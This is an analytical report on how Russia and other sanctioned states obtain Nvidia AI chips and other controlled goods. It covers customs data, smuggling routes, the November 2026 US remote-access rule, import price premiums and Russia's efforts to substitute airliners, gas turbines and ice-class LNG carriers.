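Most of these companies made only one such shipment. The total is worth about $108 million, so the average supplier sold Russia at most $360,000 of Nvidia products, not much more than the price of one server with eight accelerators. The US or EU later sanctioned nearly 80 of the companies, according to УНН's *російські компанії придбали компоненти Nvidia на понад €100 млн в обхід санкцій* (2026). If they were typical, many had already made their only shipment, so sanctioning them did little to reduce Russia's supply.

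Some of the goods went through the EU. Luminor, a Finnish logistics company, delivered Nvidia chips at least once to Mayak, a St Petersburg company under EU sanctions. Luminor's chief executive faces charges of violating sanctions, which he denies. The records list another Finnish company, Finnlife, as the agent for a shipment of Nvidia computer equipment from Türkiye to Mayak, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Russia purchased more than €100 million worth of Nvidia chips* (2026). Finnlife's owner also denies breaking sanctions and says that EU customs authorities cleared all its cargo.

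### What $108 million would buy

The customs total covers all kinds of Nvidia products, including some that are no use for training a large AI model. Ukrainian military intelligence found an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small computing module, in a Russian S-71 cruise missile (Faisal, 2026, *Over $108 Million in Nvidia Chips Reached Russia Despite Sanctions*). Nvidia also makes graphics cards for gamers.

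Even if Russia had spent the whole sum on accelerators, it could have bought only a few thousand. Tom's Hardware reported that Sharetronic, a Chinese data-centre supplier, sold 308 servers containing restricted chips to a subsidiary in Shenzhen for $92 million in May and June 2025. That is about $299,000 a server, or $37,000 a chip if each server held eight. The table repeats the calculation with two other published prices.

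| Source of the price | Price per chip | Chips for $108m | Share of world stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 56 restricted Nvidia chips that Chinese universities and institutes bought for $1.7m | $30,000 | 3,600 | 0.018% |
| Sharetronic's 308 servers | $37,000 | 2,900 | 0.014% |
| 36,000 newer Blackwell chips for ByteDance, at $2.5bn | $69,000 | 1,600 | 0.008% |

The first price comes from C4ADS (2026), a research group. The last two prices include the rest of the server, so they overstate the price of the chip alone.

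The research group Epoch AI estimates the world stock at 20.2 million AI chips, a figure used in *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a study of how to enforce international AI agreements. At the middle price, Russia's recorded spending could have bought about one in 7,000 of these chips.

### Why the customs total is a minimum

A single Indian exporter may have sent Russia more accelerators than Yle found in total. According to TrendForce, a market-research firm, Bloomberg reported in late 2024 that Shreya Life Sciences, a pharmaceutical company in Mumbai, had exported 1,111 Dell PowerEdge XE9680 servers to Russia. With eight accelerators each, the servers would contain about 8,900. At Sharetronic's price, the servers would be worth $332 million, about three times the value of all the Nvidia products that Yle found.

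One likely reason for the gap is that an importer who buys a Dell server may declare it as a Dell server, so a search for Nvidia products would miss the eight Nvidia chips inside. The servers may also have contained AMD or Intel accelerators, which Dell lists as compatible with this model. Neither explanation would mean that Russia received fewer accelerators.

Customs data can also understate imports because importers may declare too low a value or describe the goods as something else. Smuggled chips may not appear at all, particularly if they enter from another member of Russia's customs union. The €100 million is therefore a minimum for the value of Russia's Nvidia imports. The 2,900 chips are the most that this recorded sum could have bought at one particular price, not an estimate of how many accelerators Russia has.

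Adding Shreya's servers to the customs total gives up to 11,800 chips, or about 0.06% of the world stock. This figure may count some chips twice, and it leaves out any that investigators haven't found.

Satellites are unlikely to fill the gap. Koopmanschap and Barten think satellite surveillance reliably finds data centres that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, but might miss smaller ones. All of Shreya's servers could fit in a data centre using just under 10 megawatts, or Russian buyers could have spread them over dozens of sites.

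### An offer of 80 servers

Sellers now openly advertise AI chips to Russian buyers. In November 2026 WireScreen, a company that collects data on Chinese businesses, identified several Chinese firms offering restricted Nvidia chips to Russia on public Telegram channels. WireScreen's *The Malaysia–Hong Kong–Russia Chip Pipeline* focuses mainly on Foshan Runli Technology, a reseller in southern China that has posted dozens of these advertisements since November 2025.

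On 12 October Runli advertised 80 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips. They were in Malaysia, and Runli planned to send them to Hong Kong and then to Russia, or to any other country by agreement. This type of server holds eight chips, so the offer covered 640. At the $69,000 a chip implied by ByteDance's Malaysian project, the chips would be worth about $44 million. One sale of this size would equal about 40% of all the Nvidia imports since February 2022 that Yle found.

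There is no proof that the 80 servers reached Russia, or even that Runli owned them. A reseller can advertise stock that belongs to someone else, and several resellers can advertise the same stock, so adding up offers could greatly exaggerate the supply. Trade data do show, however, that Runli has shipped semiconductors and servers to Russian companies within the past three years. The company declined to comment.

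Another advertisement from the same day offered two Lenovo servers with eight H200 chips each, and promised official import into Russia with tax paid and a full set of documents. Such a sale might well appear in Russian customs data, but perhaps only as two Lenovo servers, with no mention of the chips inside.

According to TrendForce, some Russian companies say that chip supply isn't a problem, and many claim that availability has improved. This may be true for a firm that needs a few servers, but it is weak evidence that a buyer could get tens of thousands of identical chips, since a reseller with 80 servers can't fill an order that large.

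### Smuggling to China

China's market for restricted accelerators is much larger than Russia's. Dozens of Chinese sellers list H100s, H200s and newer Nvidia chips on the shopping site AliExpress, according to WireScreen. WireScreen's *PLA Has Been Acquiring America's Most Advanced AI Chips* (2026) also describes more than 3,800 Chinese military and government procurement records from 2019 to 2025, over 540 of which name a specific accelerator. These records are better evidence of demand than the listings are of supply, but they don't always mean the chips arrived.

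Estimates of the amount smuggled depend heavily on how investigators look for it. C4ADS identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. They were worth about $13.4 million in total, or roughly 360 chips at Sharetronic's price. Sharetronic's two months of sales were worth nearly seven times as much and involved about 2,460 chips. A few large deals probably account for much of the trade, so a list of individual shipments can miss most of it.

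Ownership data are consistent with far more smuggling than anyone has documented. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million accelerators to the companies that own them and attributed another 1.12 million to China. Small known companies and unknown owners hold the remaining 3.36 million. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that hundreds of thousands to millions of chips have no known owner. Many of these chips are probably held lawfully, because small companies have no duty to tell researchers what they buy.

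Some of the chips in China are legal. In January 2026 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the export controls, stopped presuming that it would refuse licences for certain accelerators, including the H200. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) provides for case-by-case review instead. Finding an H200 in a Chinese data centre is therefore no longer enough to show that someone smuggled it.

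### The allegations against Nvidia's customers

The United States has brought a criminal case over the alleged smuggling of servers made by Supermicro, an American company that uses Nvidia's chips in its products. One defendant, co-founder Wally Liaw, has pleaded not guilty, according to *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026). If the prosecutors are right, the smuggling began much closer to the manufacturer than it does with most missile parts.

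Another dispute concerns Megaspeed International, a Singapore company that Bloomberg and *The New York Times* have reported is the largest buyer of Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. C4ADS gives it as an example of opaque corporate ownership. Ownership matters because US controls apply to companies with a Chinese parent wherever they are, so a seller that gets the ownership wrong can break the rules even if the chips never leave Singapore. Unclear ownership doesn't prove that Megaspeed diverted any chips.

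Members of the US Congress have questioned Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, about the supply of AI chips to China. УНН reported that he answered 138 times that he did not recall and 122 times that he did not know. His answers neither confirm nor rebut the allegations about that supply. US law requires Nvidia to check who ends up with its products. Yle asked the company how it does this and how it keeps its products out of Russia, but Nvidia did not respond to the interview request.

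The scandal seems to have affected Russia's supply too. RBC-Ukraine, citing the YouTube channel Gamers Nexus, reported that H100s and H200s had been reaching Russia from China through a network of shell companies. When the scandal broke, the Chinese middlemen ran short of stock and urgently tried to order from an independent American IT company, which refused for fear of prosecution. The disruption coincided with Huang's departure as chief executive, although Nvidia has since reinstated him. If this account is right, Russia's supply depends partly on surplus chips in China, and pressure on the Chinese market can reduce it without anyone stopping a shipment to Russia.

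### Renting chips abroad

A company can use AI chips without importing them if it rents time in a foreign data centre. It sends its data and software over the internet and gets the results back the same way. If it trains an AI model, the model is a set of files that it can download or carry home.

Chinese companies have used both methods. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that in March 2025 Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with hard drives full of data to build AI models on Nvidia chips in data centres there. They planned to take the finished models back to China. Malaysia's trade ministry said it was checking the report, according to Fortune (2025).

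Reuters' *ByteDance Got Around Block on Nvidia Blackwell Chips* (2026) describes a plan by ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, to work with a Southeast Asian firm, Aolani Cloud, to install about 500 Nvidia systems in Malaysia. The systems would contain roughly 36,000 chips and could cost more than $2.5 billion. That is about three times as many chips as Russia could have received from Shreya's servers and the imports Yle recorded combined.

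Renting is easier than smuggling at this scale because the data centre can buy its chips openly and get software, repairs and spare parts from Nvidia. The customer also doesn't need to find a power supply. But the customer depends on a foreign company that can cut off its access at any time, which is a serious weakness when most governments want to stop it.

### The remote-access rule of November 2026

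Until recently, US controls focused on where a chip went and who owned the company that received it. On 19 November 2026 the United States extended them to some companies that rent access to chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the exporter knows the data centre will provide a large amount of computing to certain companies. These are companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or in "Country Group D:5", a list of countries under a US arms embargo that includes China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.

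The rule also covers chips that are already abroad. A data centre that starts serving such customers after receiving its chips must get a licence. Data centres that were already serving them have 90 days from 19 November, until mid-February 2027, to get one or "face future export restrictions". Systems that recommend products or videos on shopping sites and social media are exempt.

The threshold for a large amount of computing is 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Morrison Foerster. A chip's TPP is the number of trillions of operations it can perform each second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An H100 can perform about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. The threshold equals about 760 H100s.

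Splitting the work between buildings does not necessarily avoid the rule, because data centres count as one if their operator has networked them to share resources and balance work as a single system. But a customer could rent less than the threshold from each of several unconnected companies. This would be inconvenient for training one large model, because the chips need to exchange data constantly, but much less of a problem for running many copies of a finished model, because the copies can work separately.

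BIS now also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it thinks the risk of diversion is unusually high. American-owned companies in these countries are exempt if the exporter meets reporting requirements. The bureau may also punish countries that tolerate evasion, for example by restricting imports from them. Such a rule could hurt a legitimate data-centre industry, but it gives governments that profit from the industry a strong reason to find out who its customers are.

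Enforcement will depend on identifying those customers. Data centres must investigate who owns a company, directly or indirectly. A front company registered in a third country is meant to defeat that check. Like the American threats to foreign banks, the rule works best on companies with something to lose, which here means data centres that want more American chips.

The rule may already have made one route to Russia harder. On the day it took effect, the reseller Runli told its Telegram readers that they could no longer assume chips in Malaysia or Hong Kong were legal to re-export. Runli has no obvious reason to exaggerate the obstacles to its own sales, although a warning could help it justify a higher price. It is unclear how many of its earlier offers were lawful, since the United States already restricted B300 exports to both China and Russia.

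In the rule, BIS takes a position on whether earlier arrangements to serve Chinese customers remotely were legal. Morrison Foerster considers that position contestable, and it may be challenged in court. The public can comment on the rule until 19 January 2027.

### AI computing in Russia, Iran and North Korea

WireScreen reports that Russia is not developing frontier AI models and that its AI industry is far behind those of the United States and China. Russia uses advanced chips mainly to support its defence industry. The evidence on imports fits this, since a few thousand accelerators could run existing models for many military users, analyse drone images or train small specialised models, but would not match the 36,000 newer chips in ByteDance's single Malaysian project.

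Russia also uses Nvidia chips in its weapons, such as the Jetson module in the S-71 missile. Modules like this let a weapon process images without a link to a distant computer. Their small size makes them easy to smuggle, so a country could have quite advanced AI in its drones but very little capacity to train large models.

Iran's accelerator imports are harder to estimate. The closest financial evidence is FinCEN's finding that companies suspected of buying export-controlled technology for Iran handled about $413 million in 2024. That would have bought about 11,000 accelerators at $37,000 each if Iran had bought nothing else. The real number was probably much smaller, because Iran's drones and missiles need many other electronic parts. But Iran could probably have paid for a modest data centre if it had found a seller and made this a priority.

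North Korea could probably afford one too. At the same price, about 2,700 accelerators would cost $100 million, which is less than a tenth of what it stole in cryptocurrency in 2024. The worldwide ownership figures don't show whether it has any, because they give no separate total for North Korea, Iran or Russia. Any accelerators in these countries would be among the 3.36 million that belong to small or unknown owners.

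North Koreans can also use AI without any AI chips in the country. The Bybit hackers, for example, had accounts with ChatGPT and DeepSeek. A few such accounts use far too little computing to reach the remote-access rule's threshold, and the AI companies themselves have to work out who is behind them.

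## How much gets through, at what price, delay and quality

Seized shipments and parts from crashed drones show that evasion works, but they don't show how far Russia's total imports fell. Economists can estimate this from Russian customs records and the accounts of the firms that used the goods. Records this detailed are rare for Iran and North Korea, so nearly all the good evidence on volume and price is about Russia.

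### The total effect on imports

*Trade Sanctions* (Egorov, Korovkin and colleagues, 2025) matches Russia's customs records to a hand-compiled list of export bans imposed by 35 countries. The bans covered around 6,000 detailed product codes and 36% of Russia's prewar imports by value.

Trade with Russia would probably have fallen after the invasion even without sanctions, so Egorov and his colleagues compared the change in sanctioned trade with the change in unsanctioned trade, a method called difference-in-differences. In an invented example, Russia's imports of sanctioned German bearings fall from $100 million to $36 million, while its imports of unsanctioned German toys fall from $100 million to $80 million. Without sanctions, bearing imports would probably have fallen to $80 million too, so sanctions removed $44 million of that, or 55%.

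The real figure was also 55% on average, and it grew to nearly 72% by December 2023. The method works only if both kinds of trade would otherwise have changed by the same proportion, which is plausible because they had moved together before the war.

These estimates leave out China, Türkiye and other countries that stayed fairly friendly with Russia. Russia's imports of sanctioned products from those countries rose by nearly 150%. Across all suppliers, its imports of sanctioned products fell by 27% compared with other products, so Russia made up for about half of its loss.

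Russian customs records list both the country that shipped a product and the country that made it. About two thirds of the increase in shipments from friendly countries was goods made in the countries that had banned their sale. This is a bigger role for resale than Ito or Risinger and Hilgenstock found. But Egorov and his colleagues studied far more products, and their data end in 2023, so they would miss any later replacement of these goods by Chinese-made ones.

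Estimates for the 50 codes on the Common High Priority (CHP) list conflict more sharply. Risinger and Hilgenstock found that the value of Russia's CHP imports fell by more than half for an extended period. *Working Around Sanctions* (Emlinger and Lefebvre, 2025), a study for the French research centre CEPII, found that Russia had fully replaced the lost quantity for 73% of the codes by 2023. *Monitoring the Impact of Sanctions on the Russian Economy* (Astrov, Teti and colleagues, 2024) put Russia's 2023 supply of high-priority goods at 60% to 170% of the 2021 level.

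Part of the conflict comes from counting codes instead of dollars. If Russia replaced its supply of the 36 smallest codes but lost most of its supply of the 14 largest, it would have replaced 72% of the codes, but its total imports of these goods could still have halved. However, Emlinger and Lefebvre think the dollar value of these imports rose, which contradicts Risinger and Hilgenstock. Emlinger and Lefebvre relied partly on Russian customs declarations, while Risinger and Hilgenstock used the figures that Russia's trading partners publish.

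Simola (2026), in *The Effects of Economic Sanctions on Russia*, compared both kinds of record for five high-priority products, including processors, transistors and printed circuits. In both, trade in all five was lower in 2024 than in 2021. This suggests that the fall in electronics trade is real, but five selected products aren't enough to prove it.

More recent trade figures are harder to interpret. China sold Russia $1.9 billion of high-priority goods in the first half of 2025, about 7% less than a year earlier, according to OSW, a Warsaw think tank. China's total exports to Russia then grew by more than 20% in the first half of 2026, to $61 billion, according to *China-Russia bilateral goods trade increased rapidly in the first half* (2026) by BOFIT, the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies. That total covers all goods, including cars and clothing, and higher prices may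 account for some of the growth. BOFIT thought higher prices explained much of the rise in trade between the two countries from 2021 to 2024, according to The Moscow Times (2025).

### What Russia pays

Customs records rarely list unit prices, so economists estimate them by dividing the value of a shipment by the number or weight of the goods. Between 2021 and 2024, the value of China's ball bearing exports to Russia rose by 76% while the quantity fell by 13%, so the price per bearing roughly doubled. For tapered roller bearings it nearly quadrupled, according to Ma (2025), in *Despite their ‘no limits’ friendship, Russia is paying a nearly 90% markup*.

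A rising price isn't necessarily a penalty on Russia, because other buyers may be paying more too. The price premium compares Russia with those buyers:

premium = (price Russia pays ÷ price other buyers pay − 1) × 100%

Published estimates vary widely, mainly because they compare different prices.

| Estimate | Prices compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Risinger and Hilgenstock, Chinese CHP goods, 2025 | What Russia pays China and what China's other customers pay | About 300% premium |
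| Risinger and Hilgenstock, CHP goods from all suppliers | What Russia pays and the world market price | Below 50% premium for most of the war |
| BOFIT, sanctioned Chinese goods | What Russia paid in 2024 and in 2021 | 87% rise |
| Emlinger and Lefebvre, CHP goods from countries without sanctions | What Russia paid before and after the invasion, relative to other buyers | 122% rise |

The two premiums from Risinger and Hilgenstock can both be right, even though Russia buys most of its CHP goods from China. Suppose China sells a part to Russia for $40 and to everyone else for $10, while the world average is $30 because German and Japanese versions cost more. Russia pays 300% more than China's other customers for the Chinese part. If it buys three quarters of its parts from China and the rest elsewhere at $30, it pays $37.50 on average, which is only 25% above the world average.

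The 300% figure may also overstate how badly China treats Russia. A factory that used to buy German lathes will probably want the best Chinese ones, and one customs code covers the best and the cheapest. Russia was already paying China a premium in 2021, and Risinger and Hilgenstock suggest that it may have been buying better goods than China's other customers, or ordering too little to get a discount. They also warn that their results depend heavily on how they treat extreme prices, and they do not claim that export controls caused the premium. The premium across all suppliers seems to have fallen in recent months.

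News reports compare BOFIT's 87% with a 9% price rise, but they disagree about which prices rose by 9%. Ukrinform's *China raises prices on military-related exports to Russia due to sanctions*, citing the *Financial Times*, reported that they were the prices of similar Chinese goods sold to other countries. Ma took them to be the prices Russia paid other countries for sanctioned goods.

Ukrinform's version is probably correct, because Korhonen and Simola (2025), summarizing their own research in *From Sanctions to Price Surges*, say they compared China's export prices to Russia with its prices to other destinations. Ma's version would also be hard to reconcile with their other results. Turkish prices rose 25–55% more for sanctioned goods than for other exports, and the average price of controlled goods from 14 countries rose by 75%.

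On that reading, the price Russia paid rose by about 72% relative to what China's other customers paid (1.87 ÷ 1.09 = 1.72). This is a change in the relative price, not a premium, so it doesn't contradict the 300%. For example, if Russia was already paying twice as much as other customers in 2021, a further 72% rise would bring it to 3.4 times as much, a premium of about 240%.

### Who receives the extra money

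Emlinger and Lefebvre ruled out other explanations and concluded that most of the rise in Russia's import prices went to sellers as higher profit margins. Russia hadn't switched to more expensive countries, since the countries that later imposed sanctions had charged 78% more than others for the same types of product before the war. Goods that neighbours bought from the West and resold were not unusually expensive either. Transport and insurance added 3%, while sellers' own prices rose by 9%.

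That conclusion fits Russia's imports as a whole, but it is less convincing for CHP goods. When these goods came from countries that had not sanctioned Russia, sellers' prices rose by about 45%, and the ratio of the price at the Russian border to the seller's price rose by about 54%. Compounded, the two increases give the 122% in the table. The estimates are too imprecise to show which increase was larger.

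Ordinary freight can't explain a gap this large at the border, although Emlinger and Lefebvre treat it as transport and insurance. According to ArmyInform's *«No-Limits Friendship» at Triple the Price* (2026), Ukraine's foreign intelligence service claims that sending a container by rail from Suzhou to Moscow cost about $9,000 in August 2026, up from about $4,300 in July 2025. For a container holding $100,000 of goods, that increase would add less than 5% to the cost of the goods. The rest of the gap may come from middlemen's charges or from false values on one side's customs forms.

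The Chinese premium rose with China's share of the market, which suggests that Chinese sellers charge more mainly because Russia has few alternatives. Part of the premium could also compensate them for the risk of American sanctions, but Risinger and Hilgenstock saw no immediate jump after the US order on foreign banks in December 2023. A source close to the Russian government complained to Reuters that China's behaviour was sometimes "outright robbery", The Moscow Times reported.

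### Delay and quality

The evidence on delay is much weaker than the evidence on price. Customs records show when goods crossed a border but not when the buyer wanted them. Complaints like those from A7's customers in September 2025 suggest that payment problems delay some orders, but they don't show how many.

Date codes on recovered parts put a rough upper limit on delivery time. The newest dated parts in the Geran-4 drone that Ukraine shot down in August 2026 were less than five and a half months old, but they show only the fastest delivery. Two other parts were at least 19 months old, although they could have spent most of that time in a lawful distributor's warehouse. Neither figure shows how much sooner a buyer not under sanctions would have received the same parts.

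The quality of Russia's imports seems to have fallen, but most of the evidence is indirect. Emlinger and Lefebvre compared the cost of Russia's pre-war mix of imports with the cost of what it actually bought. The cost of the old mix rose by more than 50% during 2022 before settling at about 20% above its level at the end of 2021. Russia's actual import prices rose less because it had switched to suppliers in cheaper countries. They infer that the new goods were worse, although a German product can also cost more because of its brand or German wages.

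Trademark records support part of this account. *Decision to leave* (Chupilkin, Javorcik and colleagues, 2024) found that Russia's imports of goods with Western trademarks fell sharply after March 2022. Simola cites Russian surveys in which buyers often found substitutes worse, particularly Chinese ones. Her summary gives no sample size, but the surveys are still useful because they asked people who had used the goods.

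Reliable defect rates are harder to find. Some chips in recovered weapons are counterfeit, but wreckage is a poor guide to how many fakes Russia buys, because a factory that tests its chips will throw out the fakes that don't work. The discarded chips still cost the factory money and may delay production.

The loss of warranties and software support is also hard to measure. A smuggled lathe may work well until its control software fails, and then the maker can refuse to send an update or a technician. Customs records would show the same price for the lathe with or without that support, so the published premiums probably understate what Russia pays for equally useful equipment. For example, a bearing that costs twice as much and lasts half as long costs four times as much per hour of use.

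### A tolerable tax or lost capacity

Russia can afford even the highest estimate of the premium. At the rate of early 2025, it spends about $3.8 billion a year on high-priority goods from China. If it pays four times the normal price for all of them (a 300% premium), about $2.9 billion of that is extra cost, roughly 2% of the $132 billion it earned from selling goods to China in the year to April 2026. This calculation is rough because the 300% figure is an average over quantities, not dollars, but the extra cost would have to be many times larger to stop Russia from buying.

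A senior Western official argued the opposite in UNITED24 Media, saying that an 80% price rise "almost" halves what Russia can buy. That is about right for a buyer with a fixed budget, who would get 44% less, but Russia's budget for these goods isn't fixed. In 2024 it spent 76% more on Chinese ball bearings than in 2021 and got 87% as many. If its spending had stayed the same, it would have got only half as many.

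The same premium would be much harder for a poor country to pay. Ten thousand accelerators at $37,000 each cost $370 million, or $1.48 billion at a 300% premium. That would be about 1% of Russia's yearly sales to China, but about 40% of all the foreign currency North Korea earned in 2024.

Russia's economy also seems to have coped. Itskhoki and Ribakova (2024), in *The Economics of Sanctions*, describe the effect of sanctions as mixed, with only a moderate contraction in official statistics. But those statistics are a poor measure of lost capacity, because government spending can hide it. Simola reports that state support for the economy came to about 12–13% of GDP between 2022 and 2025. She concludes that sanctions have imposed real costs, though not enough to stop the war.

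The accounts of individual firms show more damage. Egorov and his colleagues used the balance sheets of more than two million Russian firms to compare those that had imported goods that were later sanctioned with those that hadn't. The importers' revenue fell by 14% relative to the others, and by about 20% in science and technology. Competitors didn't make up for the lost output. Firms that had done military-related work for the state also lost revenue, which suggests that Russia didn't protect its war industry by leaving all the shortages to civilian firms.

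The government did not compensate the affected firms with extra orders. The yearly value of the public contracts they won fell by 31% relative to other firms. Firms that had not imported sanctioned goods also lost sales if their suppliers or customers had depended on such imports.

Other data suggest a similar link between missing inputs and lost output. According to the economics website Econs, when imported inputs fell by an amount equal to 1% of Russian manufacturers' production costs, output fell by 0.88% in the same quarter. This is the average for 2020 to late 2024, and the link was stronger when sanctions first hit in 2022. Part of the link reflects falling demand, because a factory with fewer orders needs fewer parts. The estimate also excludes carmakers, whose losses were large enough to distort the average.

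Russian firms had some success replacing imports with domestic products. According to bne IntelliNews, Simola found that Russia had replaced some fairly complex radio equipment but not simple cables. A factory can therefore lose production because it lacks a simple, inexpensive part.

The missing goods seem to have hurt Russia more than the higher prices did. There is good evidence of a lasting loss, but little sign so far that it grows over time, since the fall in revenue at the affected firms was about the same in 2022 and 2023. Two years may be too short to tell, because a machine tool can run for many years before it needs a part or a software update that only its maker can supply.

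## What sanctions have denied, and the limits of domestic chipmaking

Russia can usually get a controlled bearing or microchip if it pays enough. It has had much less success getting new Western airliners, large gas turbines, icebreaking gas carriers, contract production of advanced chips, and the machines that print chips.

Sanctions have only delayed some of these goods, because Russia is building its own versions. One way to tell delay from denial is to compare the number of working machines Russia has now with the number it planned.

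### New airliners

In February 2022 foreign aircraft made up more than 80% of the fleets of Russia's 20 largest airlines, according to the Kennan Institute, a research centre in Washington. Western leasing companies demanded 515 aircraft back, but Russia kept most of them and put them on its own register.

Under sanctions, Russia has stopped receiving new Western aircraft. In 2021 Russian airlines added 52 airliners, 30 of them from Airbus and Boeing. By August 2025 Russia had added only 13 more, according to UNITED24 Media. All 13 were Russian-made, and one is used to carry a deputy prime minister rather than paying passengers.

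Russian factories were supposed to fill the gap with 127 aircraft between 2023 and 2025 but delivered about a tenth of that, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Restores Old Planes to Address Growing Airline Fleet Shortages* (2026). The most important planned aircraft is the MC-21, a medium-sized jet meant to replace the Airbus A320 and Boeing 737. In 2022 the head of Rostec, the state conglomerate that builds it, promised serial production in 2024. The date then moved to 2025 and later 2026, and Rostec halved its production target to 36 aircraft a year by 2030, according to Dengi.ua's *Import Substitution Collapses*. Certification and the first deliveries are now due in 2027 (Prime's *Сертификация самолетов МС-21 и SJ-100 запланирована на 2027 год* (2026)). Officials have also blamed a lack of financing for these delays, so sanctions are not the only cause.

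The 2015 nuclear deal briefly allowed Iran to buy new aircraft, and Iran Air ordered about 200 from Airbus, Boeing and the Franco-Italian maker ATR. Airbus needed American licences too, because its jets contain American parts. Iran Air had received 16 aircraft when American sanctions returned in August 2018.

### Keeping the old fleet flying

Russia has been better at keeping the aircraft it already had. CargoForwarder's *Russia keeps grounding aircraft* (2026) gives figures from the newspaper Kommersant for the 11 largest airlines in summer 2026.

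| Airline | Fleet | Out of service | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aeroflot Group (state-owned) | 349 | 37 | 11% |
| S7 | 104 | 33 | 32% |
| Nordwind | 27 | 12 | 44% |
| Azur Air | 23 | 17 | 74% |
| All 11 airlines | 673 | About 130 | 19% |

Sanctions probably explain about 60 of the 130 groundings. CargoForwarder attributes all 130 to missing parts, tools and instruments, but about 10% of a fleet is normally in maintenance during the summer. Aeroflot Group's groundings are close to normal. The aviation regulator reports fewer aircraft out of service, with 1,088 of 1,135 operating in October 2025, though it may be counting aircraft that are only briefly in the workshop as operating.

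The newest Western aircraft have suffered most, according to The Moscow Times' *Fleet Groundings Mount at Several Russian Airlines as Sanctions Strain Maintenance* (2026). S7's main problem is the Pratt & Whitney engines on its 32 Airbus A320neos, which need regular overhauls abroad. Airlines in other countries have had problems with the same engine but can send it to an authorised workshop. Large long-haul aircraft are also in poor shape. Ukraine's Foreign Intelligence Service claims that fewer than 60 of Russia's 93 foreign wide-body aircraft are fit to fly. The agency has an interest in a low figure, but its claim is consistent with the state of Nordwind's fleet, where six of the nine large Airbuses and Boeings are out of service.

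Sanctions also appear to have done less damage than planners expected. In November 2025 the Russian government approved a plan for Russian-made aircraft to make up half of the fleet by 2030. The chief economist of the state development bank VEB.RF has since warned that the share may reach only 30%, as www1.ru (2026) reported. This is partly because deliveries are late, and partly because airlines are keeping foreign aircraft longer now that Russian engineers have proved better than expected at repairing them.

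Repairs can't expand the fleet, however, so airlines are bringing back mothballed Soviet and Russian jets, some of them reportedly 30 years old. *Russia asks Vietnam for planes as seized Western fleet falls apart* (Euronews, October 2026) reported that Moscow had proposed renting Vietnamese aircraft with crews and maintenance. The aircraft would be Airbuses or Boeings, so the Vietnamese airlines would risk secondary sanctions.

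### Gas turbines

A large gas turbine burns gas to spin a generator, and its blades must withstand gas hotter than their melting point. Siemens Energy, GE Vernova and Mitsubishi dominate the world market, and all three are based in countries that restrict exports to Russia.

Rostec now makes its own turbine, the GTD-110M, which generates roughly 110 megawatts. By July 2026 it had built only four production units, according to EnergyLand's *Ростех изготовил четвертую серийную турбину ГТД-110М для ТЭК*. Together they would supply less than half of the gigawatt that one of the largest AI data centres needs. But the turbine evidently works, since the first production unit has run for more than 12,000 hours at a power station in southern Russia, or about 16 months of continuous operation (EnergyLand's *Первая серийная турбина большой мощности ГТД-110М наработала более 12 000 часов*).

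Russia's main turbine maker, Power Machines, has a larger model. By October 2026 it had tested an updated version and was preparing to ship it (Prime, *"Силовые машины" испытали и готовят к отгрузке турбину ГТЭ-170.2*, 2026). A 300-megawatt turbine was still at the preliminary design stage that month (Prime, *"Силовые машины" обсуждают новую газовую турбину на 300 МВт*, 2026). Sanctions have therefore caused a delay of some years for medium-sized turbines, and Russia has no replacement yet for the largest ones.

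Power Machines may struggle to speed up. In November 2026 the energy ministry said the company was late with 30 of 36 turbines, according to Kommersant's *Минэнерго сообщило о задержке поставок 30 турбин «Силовыми машинами»* (2026). Steam turbines were up to two years late, and Russia abandoned plans to modernise 2 gigawatts of generating capacity as a result. Russia has built steam turbines for decades, so the loss of foreign suppliers doesn't fully explain these delays. The delays suggest that the company has little spare capacity to replace imported gas turbines as well.

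Russia still gets some foreign power equipment. The Insider found that the American brand Dresser-Rand and Britain's Rolls-Royce were among the top five suppliers of energy equipment to Russia in 2024, almost entirely because of a few one-off shipments. Such shipments can include used equipment. One lucky purchase can keep a pipeline or power station running, but the government can't plan a construction programme around it.

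Iran depends less on foreign suppliers for large gas turbines than Russia did. Its engineering group MAPNA builds them to a design it licensed from Siemens before the toughest sanctions. A country that learns to make a product under licence can keep making it after the licence ends, although its version may fall behind newer models.

### Gas carriers that can break ice

Russia's Arctic LNG 2 plant cools natural gas into a liquid on the Arctic coast, where only special ships can collect it in winter. Arc7 ships can break through ice up to 2.1 metres thick and operate at −52°C. The Zvezda shipyard in Russia's Far East was meant to build 15 of them for the plant.

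The first entered service in December 2025 and the second left the yard in August 2026, according to MarineLink's *Russian Ice-class LNG Carrier heads out via Northern Sea Route* (2026). The plant now has three ships, including an older one that South Korea built for another project. Sovcomflot, the state shipping company, expects a third ship from Zvezda very soon and two more by the end of 2027. Its chief executive would not give a date for the last of the 15, saying it depended on the yard (Kommersant's *«Совкомфлот» получит два арктических газовоза в 2027 году* (2026)).

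That schedule would give Russia five new ships, a third of the planned number, but it is unclear how much of them is Russian-made. *Russia Readies Second Homebuilt Arctic LNG Icebreaking Carrier* (Humpert, 2026) reports that Samsung Heavy Industries in South Korea built large parts of them. The hardest part to make is the membrane, a thin lining that holds the gas at about −160°C. Western suppliers had already provided the second ship's tanks when sanctions began. The next three ships may be more difficult, although Russia is reportedly developing its own membrane.

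If the third ship carries gas safely, Russia has probably solved the membrane problem or found another supplier, and sanctions have only delayed the carriers. If Zvezda can't finish any ships after the first five, sanctions will have denied Russia the other ten.

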